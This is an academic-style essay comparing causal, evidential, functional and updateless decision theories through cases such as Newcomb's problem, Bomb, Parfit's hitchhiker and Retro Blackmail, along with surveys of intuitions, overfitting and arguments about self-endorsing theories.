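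In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) present new counterexamples to CDT and EDT and say that FDT handles them all. An earlier draft called the counterexamples to CDT and EDT "fatal", but the published abstract omits the word. Few supporters of either theory would accept that description. Schwarz knows of no case in which CDT, properly spelled out, gives a bad recommendation, and suspects that Ahmed would say the same of EDT.

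Critics have found counterexamples to all these theories, so finding one doesn't settle which theory to prefer. MacAskill says that FDT's advice in Bomb is much less plausible than even the worst advice of CDT or EDT. He has a strong case if we judge the advice by what happens to the person who sees the bomb. But if we judge it by expected loss under the prior, an agent who values her life at $10 million loses only $10^−17 by taking Left in Bomb, compared with $979,000 by two-boxing in Newcomb's problem. Ranking the counterexamples by how bad they are requires choosing between these measures, and therefore taking a side in the original dispute.

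### Answering a case or redescribing it

A reply answers a counterexample if it leaves the critic's case unchanged and shows either that the theory doesn't make the recommendation the critic claims or that we should accept that recommendation. Some replies instead change a detail that the objection depends on. This can be useful if the original description was incomplete, but the critic can then fill in the missing detail and raise the objection again. One way to tell the two kinds of reply apart is to check whether the reply follows from commitments the theory's defenders made before they saw the case.

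Demski's reply follows from a commitment that predates the counterexample, since Dai had been ranking policies by the prior since 2009 and MacAskill published Bomb in 2019. Dai's question about the simulation also follows from an earlier commitment, because UDT policies have always assigned acts to observations, which makes what the simulated agent observes relevant. Dai's reply answers the version of Bomb in which the simulated agent sees an empty box. It doesn't defend UDT against Bomb*, where the predictor predicts what the agent would do on seeing a bomb.

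Functional decision theory (FDT) requires only that the forecast and the agent's choice depend on the same function, not that the agent might be a simulation. When Yudkowsky and Soares introduced FDT in 2017, they explained it with pocket calculators. Two calculators give the same answer because they compute the same function, and this explanation doesn't depend on any uncertainty about which calculator is which.

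*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) redescribes Bomb differently, making the predictor an extortionist who encrypts a company's data and demands $100, but would rather leave alone a company that will refuse. Refusing to pay seems much more sensible than taking Left in the original. But the extortionist's motive doesn't change the agent's payoffs or the probabilities, and it may make refusing more appealing only because people admire those who stand up to extortion. MacAskill had tried to exclude such feelings by making the predictor long dead and the agent the last person alive.

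Defenders of other theories do the same. *Pragmatic FDT* also defends EDT in the smoking lesion problem, arguing that the agent sees only the correlation between smoking and cancer and doesn't know about the lesion. Abstaining would then be sensible, but in the standard problem the agent does know about the lesion. *Egan and Agents* instead revises EDT and leaves the case unchanged, which amounts to admitting that the original version was wrong.

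Newcomb's Revenge is harder to classify. Yudkowsky and Soares had excluded problems of this kind five years before Schwarz proposed it, so their defenders didn't invent the restriction to escape his case. But the two had also admitted that they couldn't define fairness, so it is hard to say exactly what they were committed to.

A reply can pass this check and still be wrong, since a theory's defenders may have been committed to something absurd from the start. Ten years before Bomb, counterfactual mugging showed that UDT agents will accept a guaranteed loss for the sake of a case that didn't happen. MacAskill's Bomb raised the loss from $100 to a painful death. Whether that should change anyone's mind depends on how far we can trust our judgements about a situation that would arise once in a trillion trillion times.

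## How much evidence do intuitions about cases provide?

Some critics reject UDT because of what it recommends in Bomb, and some of its defenders reject CDT because it recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Both groups treat judgments about which act is right in a particular case as evidence about which theory is right.

Philosophers call the usual version of this method reflective equilibrium. A theorist begins with some general principles and some verdicts she is confident of. Where they conflict, she gives up whichever she finds less credible, and continues until they all agree. Nelson Goodman described the method for rules of inference, and John Rawls for principles of justice. On the usual understanding, principles and the verdicts they imply make each other more credible.

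Suppose a theorist starts with five verdicts and checks which theories agree with them:

| Her verdict | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem: take one box | no | yes | yes |
| Smoking lesion: smoke | yes | no | yes |
| Twin prisoner's dilemma: cooperate | no | yes | yes |
| Parfit's hitchhiker: pay in the city | no | no | yes |
| Bomb: take Right | yes | yes | no |

If she gave every verdict equal weight, she would adopt FDT and change her mind about Bomb. But suppose she would also pay Schwarz's blackmailer his $1, keep Fred's $9, and refuse to pay Omega in counterfactual mugging. CDT and EDT recommend all three choices, and FDT recommends against them. EDT now matches six of her eight verdicts, CDT five and FDT four. The result depends on which cases people happen to have invented and how much weight she gives each verdict, and the method doesn't specify either.

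Anyone who argues from intuitions about cases must also explain why a verdict should count as evidence. A thermometer reading is evidence of the temperature because thermometers tend to read higher on hot days. A verdict supports a theory only if people are more likely to reach it when it is correct than when it isn't. If a person's intuition about a case is right 60% of the time, it should multiply the odds of a theory that agrees with it, against one that doesn't, by 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. However, we can't check the accuracy of intuitions the way we can test a thermometer in boiling water, because nobody has an independent list of correct answers to Newcomb-like problems.

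### Surveys about Newcomb's problem

*The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reviews three older surveys of people's verdicts and adds two new studies. After the columnist Martin Gardner discussed the problem in *Scientific American*, 652 readers sent in their choices in 1974. They had volunteered and had just read an argument for each side. MacCrimmon and Larsson ran the first controlled study in 1979, with only 19 participants, some of whom may have thought that their choice could affect the earlier prediction. To discourage this idea, Shafir and Tversky told 40 participants in 1992 that the predictor was a computer program working from an existing database. Most still took one box. Shafir and Tversky attributed this to "quasi-magical thinking", in which people act as though they could influence something without believing that they can.

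The new studies used a version of Newcomb's problem without boxes, based on the one Greene borrowed from Joyce. A game-show host offers the contestant $1,000. Before the show, a machine predicted whether she would take it. If it predicted that she would refuse, $1,000,000 went into her bank account. The machine has made two million predictions, all of them correct. Refusing the $1,000 corresponds to taking one box.

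| Survey | One box | Both boxes | Share taking one box |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Scientific American* readers, 1974 | 483 | 169 | 74% |
| MacCrimmon and Larsson, 1979 | 17 | 2 | 89% |
| Shafir and Tversky, 1992 | 26 | 14 | 65% |
| First new study | 84 | 15 | 85% |
| Second new study | 31 | 61 | 34% |

The researchers changed three things between their two studies. They added a sentence saying that the machine collects information about contestants before they arrive and bases its predictions on that. They recruited people through a different website. They also asked four comprehension questions instead of two. The first study's questions covered only the outcomes in which the machine is right, while the second study also asked how much the contestant would make if it was wrong.

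They think the extra questions mattered more than the extra sentence, because Shafir and Tversky had described the predictor in much the same way and still found that most people chose one box. They suggest that people tacitly assume two things that nearly always occur together must be causally connected, and that thinking about a mistaken prediction reminds people that the money is either already in the account or not.

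This is plausible, but confirming it would require varying the three things one at a time. Both studies also excluded about 71% of their participants (244 of 343 and 228 of 320) for failing a comprehension question or attention check or not following the instructions. We don't know how the excluded participants would have chosen if they had understood the problem.

It's also hard to say which presentation is neutral. *“Fake Options” in Newcomb’s Problem* describes a one-boxer who leaves the outcomes with a wrong prediction out of her payoff table, because she thinks it's a mistake to take them seriously when the predictor has such a good record. She would say the second study drew attention to outcomes that practically never happen, while a two-boxer would complain that the first study hid the outcomes that make the causal structure clear.

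The reversal also shows that a large majority can be weak evidence. Suppose each respondent judged independently, with a 60% chance of being right. Starting from even odds, a split of 84 to 15 would favor one-boxing by more than a trillion to one (1.5^69). By the same calculation, a split of 61 to 31 would favor two-boxing by about 190,000 to one. The respondents evidently didn't judge independently. Something about each study pushed most of its participants in the same direction, and ninety people with a shared bias may provide little more evidence than one of them.

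### From a majority to a theory

Even a stable majority for one-boxing would support EDT only with further premises. The researchers set out an argument that assumes that one-boxing reveals an evidential intuition, and that a widespread intuition is a reason to adopt a theory that vindicates it. They use their second study to deny that most people are one-boxers. But the premise about evidential intuitions is also doubtful, since FDT recommends one-boxing too, and in practice CDT may as well. The philosopher Dilip Ninan argues that anyone facing the boxes should allow some small chance that her choice affects what is in them. With the usual payoffs, a CDT agent will take one box if that chance is above one in a thousand. Ninan also points out that people's intuitions change in medical cases with the same structure, like the smoking lesion, which suggests that they weren't following EDT.

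UDT and EDT give the same advice in the standard Newcomb's problem, so even if everyone agreed that we should take one box, that would not be evidence for either theory over the other.

The people who agree with CDT may not share its reasons either. CDT's defenders explain its verdict by distinguishing a good choice from good news. Joyce's two-boxer, for example, takes the $1,000 but would be delighted to learn that she had refused it, because then she would almost certainly be rich. The researchers asked participants to imagine waking up the next morning with no memory of what they had done, and to say which choice they would prefer to learn they had made. In the second study, 56 of the 61 two-boxers hoped to learn that they had taken the $1,000. Some may just have wanted to hear that they had stuck to their plan. Still, most seem to have reached CDT's verdict without making its defenders'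 distinction.

Surveys like these can show that a verdict depends on a misreading or on the wording of the case, which is a reason to trust it less. In the second study, 31 people answered all four questions correctly and still refused the $1,000, and a survey can't show whether refusing was a mistake.

Misreading is also unlikely to explain why philosophers disagree about Newcomb's problem. In a 2020 survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers, about 31% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards one-boxing and about 40% two-boxing, with the rest undecided, unfamiliar with the problem or holding some other view. Oesterheld (2017), in *Decision Theory and the Irrelevance of Impossible Outcomes*, remarks that the solution seems obvious to both sides. In a lecture, *Degrees of freedom*, the philosopher Timothy Williamson says that experiments on people's judgments can expose weaknesses in how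 philosophers work but don't provide a replacement.

### DiGiovanni's objection to starting from verdicts

DiGiovanni (2026), in *How to not do decision theory backwards*, argues that verdicts couldn't justify a decision theory directly even if everyone shared them. By a reason for an act he means a consideration about the situation that makes the act worth choosing, such as the fact that it would certainly have better consequences. His argument is short:

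1. The verdict that I should do A is simply the claim that I have decisive reasons to do A.
2. If the verdict is justified, those reasons are what justify it.
3. So my feeling that I should do A is not a further reason to do it.

DiGiovanni imagines a friend who can't work out the odds of a dice game, feels strongly that he should play, and concludes that the winning outcomes must be likely. The friend has the order wrong, because he was supposed to use the odds to decide whether to play. DiGiovanni thinks a theorist makes the same mistake if she adopts a theory because it gives the verdicts she began with.

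He does find verdicts useful for discovering reasons. He feels that the agent should smoke in the smoking lesion problem, and when he asks himself why, the reason he finds is that deciding isn't about "managing the news". He also feels that he should cooperate in the twin prisoner's dilemma, because logic guarantees that his twin cooperates if and only if he does. But he can't physically make the twin cooperate, so cooperating for this reason sounds like managing the news after all.

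DiGiovanni could resolve the conflict by accepting that good news is what counts, which leads to EDT. Or he could say that he brings about his twin's choice in some non-physical sense. FDT's supporters suggest he can say this by thinking of himself as a decision algorithm that both players run. He replies that he seems to be a human being. There may be good arguments that a decision-maker is an algorithm, but the fact that this view lets him cooperate with his twin isn't one of them. He thinks many of FDT's supporters, including Levinstein and Soares, adopt the view mainly because it leads to verdicts they like.

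An EDT agent can accept everything that Yudkowsky and Soares's pocket calculators illustrate, so the calculators don't provide the independent argument he is asking for. To get from them to FDT, we also need the claim that an agent should choose as if she were setting the output of her decision function. That claim may be right, but the calculators don't establish it.

DiGiovanni gives examples of arguments that do start in the right place, without endorsing them all. Wolfgang Spohn defends one-boxing by suggesting that someone deliberating in front of the boxes may be discovering a decision she was already committed to. Her commitment could then have influenced the predictor, so even CDT would recommend taking one box. Another argument, from physics, is that if the laws of nature fix both the past and the future, thinking of yourself as making a difference to the past is no stranger than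 thinking of yourself as making a difference to the future.

DiGiovanni's standard doesn't favor either side in disputes over UDT's counterexamples. A critic who says only that taking Left in Bomb is crazy has given no reason, but she can easily add that Left will kill the agent and Right won't. A UDT agent who pays Omega can say that it would be irrational to abandon a plan she would have endorsed before the toss. He allows that a reason may be as vague as a dislike of this kind of inconsistency. Once both sides have stated their reasons, their verdicts add no further support, and the dispute depends on how good the reasons are.

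### Coherence and hidden reasons

A defender of reflective equilibrium could answer that justification doesn't have to run in one direction. Coherentists hold that beliefs can support each other, as crossword entries do. DiGiovanni is willing to accept that reasons can support each other, but he denies that verdicts can be part of this mutual support, because a verdict already refers to reasons beyond itself.

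But something can justify a belief without being a reason for an act. If my doctor tells me to take a drug, the drug is worth taking because of its effect on my heart, not because of her advice. Her advice still gives me good grounds to believe it's worth taking, even if I never learn how the drug works. A verdict might be evidence in the same way, and a theory that agreed with many verdicts would then have real support.

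DiGiovanni grants that intuitions can be used as predictors in this way. A strong feeling that I should cooperate with my twin might indicate that I would find good reasons to do so if I thought for long enough. How much evidence the feeling provides depends on how reliable it is, and he thinks we have little basis for trusting it. We have practice at intuiting reasons that are easy to put into words, since we usually find those reasons soon after noticing the intuition. But after years of arguing about a case, decision theorists have found most of the reasons of that kind. The others are reasons that nobody has managed to state, and we rarely discover whether an intuition was tracking one. He says he would change his mind if well-designed studies showed that people's intuitions do predict these unstated reasons.

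A supporter of UDT might offer the theory's own history as an example. Someone who felt sure before 2009 that Parfit's hitchhiker should pay, but couldn't say why, could now explain that paying is the best policy according to the prior. The intuition would count as a success if that is a good reason to pay, but a causal theorist thinks it's a bad one and would count the same intuition as a failure. Any study of the kind DiGiovanni wants would face this problem wherever the parties still disagree about which reasons are good.

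The philosopher Michael Huemer gives some verdicts a more basic role. On a view like his, seeing a table justifies me in believing there is a table without further argument, unless I have grounds for doubt. If a verdict seems clearly true, that might justify me in believing it in the same way. DiGiovanni answers that the two differ in content, because seeing a table doesn't involve claiming that I have deeper reasons for anything.

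A reader of his post adds an objection to letting verdicts justify principles. People start with different intuitions, so they could reach different equilibria, and there might then be no single correct decision theory. The reader doesn't rule this out, but thinks a method shouldn't assume it from the start.

Moving from verdicts to reasons may not reduce the disagreement much either. Isaacs and Levinstein describe how one person can find either causal or evidential reasoning about Newcomb's problem compelling, depending on how she frames the question. Both kinds of reasoning supply reasons in DiGiovanni's sense. His method prevents a theorist from settling the matter by pointing to her favorite case, but she still has to rely on her sense of which reason is stronger.

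### When a theory fits too well

In *Overfitting and Degrees of Freedom*, Williamson (2023) raises a different problem that applies even if verdicts about cases are usually right. He compares verdicts to measurements, some of which are bound to be wrong. If twenty verdicts each have a 90% chance of being correct, and their errors are independent, the chance that all twenty are correct is 0.9^20, or about 12%. A theory that agrees with all twenty is therefore probably wrong about at least one.

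Statisticians call this overfitting. Suppose that y always equals x, and that someone measures y at x = 1, 2, 3 and 4 but gets the last value wrong, recording 1, 2, 3 and 5. The curve

y = x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) / 6

passes exactly through all four points. At x = 10 it predicts 94, although the true value is 10. The straight line that fits best, y = 1.3x − 0.5, misses every point slightly but predicts 12.5. With more adjustable terms, a curve can follow the errors as easily as it follows the truth, and no point stands out as suspicious.

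Williamson thinks philosophers overfit when they add a new clause to a theory after every counterexample, and he recommends simpler theories that fit the cases less closely. He also warns that a community that abandons a theory over one bad verdict may permanently discard a true one. *Heuristics* calls the misleading cases "fool's counterexamples". Even a perfect fit might be worth little. A reader's comment on *VDT*, a humorous post, suggests that if all we want is agreement with our intuitions, asking the AI model Claude what to do may be a better decision theory than any of the formal ones.

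Defenders of any theory could use this advice, so Williamson also says what it would take to dismiss a verdict. He discusses a theory of knowledge, but the same four steps apply here. The theorist should name the mental shortcut that produced the verdict, find independent evidence that people use it, show how it leads to the verdict, and explain why we should treat the verdict as false rather than as evidence of what "rational" means.

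The survey researchers' explanation of one-boxing is only partly successful. They show how a mental shortcut, treating strong correlations as causal, would lead people to take one box. But their main evidence that people use this shortcut is the change in the same verdict it is meant to explain, and they don't show that a rational choice must be based on its causal effects. The suggestion that people misjudge Bomb because of its tiny probabilities doesn't apply to the case of Fred and his $9.

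Overfitting is a particular risk when a theory's supporters can adjust part of it. Suppose a theorist has verdicts about five cases, with two acts available in each. A fixed theory chosen without looking at her verdicts would match all five by luck about once in 32 times. If she can adjust the theory to give the answer she wants in three of the cases, only the other two test it, and it would match all five by luck once in four times.

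FDT's undefined notion of logical dependence is a part like this. It determines, for example, whether Paul should press the button that kills psychopaths. If a supporter drew the dependence graph only after deciding that Paul shouldn't press, FDT's agreement with her would be no evidence for the theory. She has much less freedom when two identical programs play the prisoner's dilemma, since any sensible account of logical dependence will make their outputs match.

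She might reply that logical dependence is fixed rather than adjustable, and that we just don't know it yet. The philosopher Kit Fine defends part of his theory of meaning in this way, comparing it to the speed of light. In *Contributions to Symposium on Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy*, Williamson answers that an unknown constant still gives a theory's supporters freedom, because they can keep changing their hypothesis about its value. He adds that theories of meaning with unrestricted use of impossible worlds allow far more freedom than Fine's.

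In *Biting Bullets*, the philosopher Daniel Greco illustrates a problem this freedom can cause. Someone rolls a die behind a screen and tells an agent that the result is a prime number. In the standard model, she is left with 2, 3 and 5, each with probability 1/3, and we can work out which bets she should take. Now suppose that she isn't sure which numbers are prime, and we add a possibility in which the die shows 4 and 4 is prime. Hearing that the number is prime no longer rules out 4. The model doesn't determine what she should believe or how she should bet, so we have to stipulate the answers. A UDT agent considers much the same kind of mathematical falsehood when she asks what would follow if her program gave an output it doesn't give.

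Williamson doesn't think that an extra part always makes a theory worse. Around 1960, Saul Kripke added possible worlds to the logic of necessity, which produced a powerful framework that people soon used in linguistics and computer science. An account of logical dependence could similarly be worth adding if it settled new cases without anyone first consulting their intuitions.

Choosing policies by the prior already leaves much less room for adjustment. Once the probabilities, the payoffs and the links between the forecast and the choice are set, the best policy can be calculated, whatever anyone feels about it. This is why UDT's supporters recommend paying Omega and taking Left in Bomb. A theory tailored to people's verdicts would probably have recommended neither.

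## What do intuitions about ideal agents show?

Defenders of UDT and FDT also appeal to intuitions about an ideally rational agent. They hold that she would not need to restrict her own options before a decision, would not want to replace her decision theory, and would reason as loving parents would want their child to reason. Each claim supports an argument against CDT and EDT. These arguments do not depend on a verdict about Bomb or Newcomb's problem, but they assume that we have a clear idea of an agent who reasons far better than we do.

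### Binding oneself to pay

In Parfit's hitchhiker, Yudkowsky and Soares put the cost of dying in the desert at $1,000,000. The driver wants $1,000. Suppose that she judges honest and dishonest promises alike with 99% accuracy. When the agent makes her promise, her expected losses are:

- If she would pay in the city: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990
- If she would refuse: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

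Now suppose that someone in the desert sells a pill that forces whoever takes it to keep her promise. A CDT or EDT agent who knows that she would otherwise refuse should be willing to give up to $979,010 for it. An FDT agent doesn't need the pill, because she will pay anyway. Yudkowsky and Soares count this in FDT's favor, and their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. In the desert, it is rational to bind oneself to pay.
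2. If it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it is also rational to perform that act without the binding.
3. So it is rational to pay in the city.

Premise 2 is the weak one. The pill is worth taking because it gets the agent a ride. Handing over the money in the city can't do that, because she has already had the ride. Greene (2013) points out in *Rationality and Success* that adding a pill produces a different decision problem. In the original, the agent can only pay or keep her money, and she can't infer which to do from CDT's advice about pills. Greene thinks she should pay, but because he judges plans from the beginning of a problem rather than acts at the time of choice.

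Yudkowsky and Soares support premise 2 by saying that an agent who predictably acts as if she had bound herself tends to get rich. They acknowledge that the argument from binding gets its "teeth" from this argument from utility. They also say, correctly, that binding oneself takes foresight and can be expensive, but a causal theorist can agree that it would be convenient not to have to bind oneself. So the argument from binding adds little to the argument from riches.

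A causal theorist might also blame the agent's circumstances. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) discusses a case from Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne that involves no predictor. Satan offers Eve half an apple, then a quarter, then an eighth, and so on, with infinitely many offers within two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 unit of utility to her, and each piece is worth its share of that. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she is expelled from Eden and loses 10 units. Accepting any given piece makes her better off, whatever she does about the others, so she accepts them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. If she could bind herself to stop after ten pieces, she would get about 0.999.

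Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne conclude that some situations exploit rational agents who can't bind themselves, and that this is no fault in decision theory. Meacham calls the general idea the Binding Principle: a bad result that arises only for agents who can't bind themselves is not a mark against the theory they follow. On this principle, the hitchhiker's death would not count against CDT. Meacham argues that we should reject the principle. Even if it is right, it can't excuse every loss. If the driver relied on a report written before the agent reached the desert, the pill would come too late to influence it. (Choosing a whole policy doesn't give Eve a best option either, since a policy of taking one more piece is always slightly better. She needs a rule that lets her settle for something good enough.)

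Meacham also distinguishes two meanings of "binding". An agent may have an extra option, like the pill, or she may have the willpower to carry out whatever she has planned. A CDT agent can take a pill, but she can't use willpower to carry out a plan that violates CDT, because then she wouldn't be following CDT. If we imagine an ideal agent as someone who sticks to her plans without outside help, we have already assumed that she doesn't follow CDT.

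### Useful dispositions and irrational acts

Philosophers debated something close to premise 2 long before FDT. In an example that David Gauthier adapted from Hume, one farmer's crops will be ready next week and his neighbor's a week later. Both will do better if they harvest together. The neighbor will help only if she expects him to return the favor, but once his own crops are in, helping her would take work and gain him nothing.

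MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* outlines Gauthier's argument in *Morals by Agreement*. Gauthier argues that it is rational to acquire a disposition to act morally towards people who share it, because this brings the most utility in dealings with others. He also argues that it is rational for someone who has the disposition to act on it. Darwall (2022) describes a further step, in which Gauthier argues that his theory, "constrained maximization", is the correct theory of rational conduct because agents should accept it.

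Gauthier assumed that people can see each other's dispositions. Greene replies that a disposition can change before it is time to act, so what matters is whether the neighbor can reliably predict what the farmer will do. If she can, the farmers' problem has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker and transparent Newcomb.

Other philosophers link the useful plan to the later act differently. *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* (McClennen, 2009) discusses Gauthier's claim that it can be rational to be disposed to follow a fair cooperative scheme instead of maximizing one's own utility. Under McClennen's theory of resolute choice, the hitchhiker pays if she resolved in the desert to do so. Under Meacham's cohesive theory, she pays even if she made no resolution, because paying was part of the best strategy according to her initial probabilities, much as in UDT.

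The standard reply is that it can be rational to acquire a disposition and still irrational to act on it. *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (Parfit 2001) adapts an example from Thomas Schelling. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, and the robber, who knows what the drug does, sees that threats are now useless. While drugged, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Taking the drug was rational, but burning the manuscripts achieves nothing and is not rational just because it results from a useful disposition.

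In another of Parfit's examples, two people live on a desert island and can read each other's intentions. One tries to enslave the other by regularly threatening to set off a bomb that would kill them both. The victim's only way to stay free is to become a person who ignores threats, and he succeeds. Then, in a momentary lapse, the bomber threatens to kill them both unless he hands over a coconut. Parfit tests three versions of Gauthier's principle:

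- **It is rational to act on a disposition if one had good reason to acquire it.** The victim should keep the coconut and die.
- **One must still have reason to believe that acquiring it made one's life go better.** The victim may now give up the coconut. But if the disposition once saved his life, he should still keep the coconut and die, even if a rescue party has just landed on the beach.
- **One must have reason to believe that having it is making one's life go better now.** The victim survives. But the hitchhiker should keep her $1,000, since in the city her disposition to pay does nothing but cost her money.

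Gauthier needs a principle that makes people keep their promises without making them die for coconuts, and none of these does both.

UDT avoids some of Parfit's objections, because a policy can be more flexible than a permanent disposition. UDT can recommend that the victim ignore threats until rescuers arrive and give up coconuts after that, when giving in can no longer make him a slave. It also doesn't recommend burning manuscripts that play no part in deterring the robber. But if no rescuers are coming, and the bomber rarely threatens people who would ignore him, UDT recommends that the victim keep the coconut and die. Its defender then has to make the same reply as in Bomb.

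### Would an ideal agent keep her own theory?

A decision theory endorses itself if it would recommend keeping itself to an agent who could choose her own theory. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the correct theory to do this. Their argument is:

1. The correct decision theory endorses itself.
2. CDT and EDT do not endorse themselves.
3. So neither is correct.

Soares and Fallenstein support premise 2 with the example of a program that follows CDT and will soon play the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. If it still follows CDT when someone copies it, both programs will defect and get a payoff of 1. If it first rewrites itself to cooperate with its copy, both will cooperate and get a payoff of 2. Rewriting itself now would cause the copy to cooperate later, so CDT recommends the rewrite.

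Suppose the program misses this chance and gets another after it has been copied. CDT now advises it not to change, even though its preferences are the same as before. CDT counts only the effects of what the program does from now on, and rewriting itself no longer affects the copy's behavior.

A CDT agent who foresees Newcomb problems will change herself for the same reason. Suppose she learns on Monday that she will face two of them on Friday. One predictor examined her on Sunday, and the other will examine her on Tuesday. Nothing she does on Monday can affect Sunday's examination, so she turns herself into an agent who will take one box from the Tuesday predictor and both from the Sunday predictor. If both predictors are 99% accurate, agents like her will average $990,000 from the Tuesday predictor and $11,000 from the Sunday predictor. UDT agents will average $990,000 from each. So CDT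 does recommend replacing itself, but with a theory, sometimes called "Son of CDT", that responds only to predictions made after the change.

Soares and Fallenstein show how much this can matter in a case they call Retro Blackmail. A researcher has obtained the original source code of a wealthy AI system. He can release a virus that will cost him and the system $150 million each, unless the system pays him $100 million. He will release it only if he is confident that the system will pay. Before he decides, the system has a chance to rewrite itself so that it can't pay. If the system would do this, he could tell from the original code and would not release the virus.

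A system that follows CDT refuses to change, because it regards the researcher's forecast as independent of anything it does now. If the system is sure that the researcher expects it to pay, it would rather lose $100 million than $150 million. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that it might even pay $49 million to prevent the change. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus.

MacAskill points out that CDT and EDT are also optimal by their own standards. Demski replies that the theories differ in self-endorsement. If agents could choose procedures for later problems, the standards of CDT and EDT would favor FDT in many of the cases Yudkowsky and Soares discuss, while FDT would endorse itself. He thinks CDT and EDT are clearly not stable in this way, but he allows that FDT may not be the only theory that is, and he leaves some doubt about whether FDT is stable at all.

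The weakest premise is the requirement that the correct theory endorse itself. Yudkowsky and Soares report that some causal theorists, including Joyce, reject it. They can hold that taking both boxes is rational and that an agent would be better off becoming someone who takes only one. Parfit defends a similar position about the theory that we should do what is best for ourselves. He argues that it can be true even if it implies that we should acquire dispositions that will later make us act irrationally.

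He also describes an objection to Gauthier from the philosopher Shelly Kagan. Gauthier once argued that his own theory is true because the self-interest theory implies that we should believe his theory instead. But if the self-interest theory is true, Gauthier's is false, because the two are incompatible. If the self-interest theory is false, it doesn't matter what it implies we should believe. The same objection applies to the argument that UDT must be correct because CDT agents would want to become more like UDT agents. It doesn't refute the argument above, which is meant to show only that CDT and EDT fail a test.

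However, a theory can easily pass this test. A rule that forbids its followers to change their rule passes, whatever else it tells them to do. UDT passes, as long as payoffs depend only on the agent's policy, because she already follows the policy with the highest expected utility by her prior. No other theory could lead her to a better policy by that prior, so she has no reason to switch, even if the prior is absurd.

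The test is more informative about CDT's failure. A CDT agent measures consequences from the present moment, so she can foresee that she will later use a different standard, and she may give something up to prevent it. An engineer would have good reason not to build such an agent.

### Guards and inmates

*FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* challenges the claim that FDT passes the test. Its example is a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and her exact copy. After the copying, chance makes one of them the guard and the other the inmate. Each learns her own role, and they can't communicate. In each cell of the table, the inmate's payoff comes first:

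| | Guard cooperates | Guard defects |
|---|---|---|
| Inmate cooperates | 3, 4 | −5, 6 |
| Inmate defects | 5, −4 | −1, 0 |

Under FDT as Yudkowsky and Soares formally define it, an agent asks what would happen if her decision function gave a different output for her own observations. The guard has observed "I am the guard" and the inmate "I am the inmate", so their acts are outputs of the same function for different inputs. The function could, without contradiction, output "cooperate" for guards and "defect" for inmates, so when the guard imagines a different output for her own input, she holds the inmate's act fixed. Defecting then looks better whatever the inmate does. The inmate reasons the same way, so both defect. Since each role is equally likely, an agent's expected payoff is (0 − 1) / 2 = −0.5.

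An agent who cooperated in either role would expect (4 + 3) / 2 = 3.5, so anyone who knew she would face this game would choose not to follow FDT in it. FDT sets the output directly and cuts its links to whatever produced it, so it would make no difference if both outputs depended on some earlier computation that they share.

A reader pointed out that Yudkowsky and Soares's preferred version of FDT, mentioned in a footnote, avoids the problem because a policy covers both roles. Of the four policies, cooperating in both roles is worth 3.5, cooperating in only one is worth 0.5, and defecting in both is worth −0.5. An agent who compares policies will therefore cooperate in both roles and has no reason to replace her theory. The essay's author accepted the correction, though he was disappointed that their main text did not use this version.

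The correction works, and it is the same one Dai made to his first version of UDT. But it also shows that Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that FDT endorses itself is false of the theory they formally defined. They say in a footnote that choosing policies would make no difference in the paper. That may be true of the paper's examples, but their claim also covers games like this one.

### The beloved daughter

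The remark by Yudkowsky and Soares about the beloved daughter can be set out as an argument:

1. It would be great news to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT.
2. The correct theory of rationality is the one we would be happiest to hear that she follows.
3. So FDT is the correct theory.

They support premise 2 by imagining parents who hide decision theory textbooks from their children, in case the children come to accept the correct theory and do worse as a result. MacAskill's objection about a world that burns followers of FDT and Dai's mixed population both cast doubt on premise 1. But premise 2 is weaker still, because we can hope that someone we love is irrational. If a robber were threatening the daughter, her parents would be glad to hear that she had taken the drug from Parfit's example.

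Parents' wishes also depend on when we ask them. Before the predictor arrives, a mother might hope that her daughter would take Left in Bomb. But if the daughter phones to say that there is a bomb in Left and asks what to do, a loving mother would surely tell her to take Right. A UDT agent could answer that if the daughter always does what her mother says, the predictor must have forecast the mother's advice too, so the mother should have been ready to say "Left". A mother who would say "Right" may love her daughter just as much, though. She and the UDT agent disagree about whether the advice should take account of a forecast already made, which was the original dispute.

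Schwarz accepts that it is interesting to ask what rule an engineer should build into an agent, and suggests a different design. Instead of changing the agent's decision theory, the engineer could change what she cares about. Suppose that two identical prisoners each serve one year if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten. If each cares about the other's sentence as much as her own, she will try to minimize the total:

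| | Other stays silent | Other confesses |
|---|---|---|
| She stays silent | 2 years | 10 years |
| She confesses | 10 years | 10 years |

Staying silent is never worse and sometimes better, so a CDT agent with these values can stay silent. Likewise, an agent with enough pride will refuse to pay a blackmailer. Such an agent still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks such problems almost never arise in a world like ours. Parents who wanted their daughter to do well could therefore teach her kindness and some pride, and let her follow CDT.

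### An agent who can prove what she will do

In these arguments, we imagine an agent without our limitations. But if we remove too many of those limitations, the agent can no longer compare her options. In standard probability theory, an agent is certain of every logical truth. Suppose the hitchhiker is such an agent, runs a deterministic program, and knows both the program and its input. She can then work out that she will pay. Her probability of refusing is zero, so EDT's formula leaves the value of refusing undefined.

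Soares and Fallenstein consider adding a little randomness, so that every act has some chance of happening. But then an agent might take the best act only if a cosmic ray had damaged her hardware. Taking it would be evidence of the damage, so an EDT agent might reject it. Schwarz thinks critics exaggerate the problem, since many theorists have argued that conditional probabilities can make sense even when the condition has probability zero. That helps if the condition is still possible, like a dart's landing on one exact point, but it is less clear that it helps when the condition contradicts the laws of logic.

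UDT has a similar difficulty, because its formula requires a probability for each history under every policy, including policies that the agent can prove she won't adopt. Logical counterfactuals are supposed to provide these probabilities. Ordinary logic can't provide them, because anything follows from a contradiction, which is also how spurious proofs arise.

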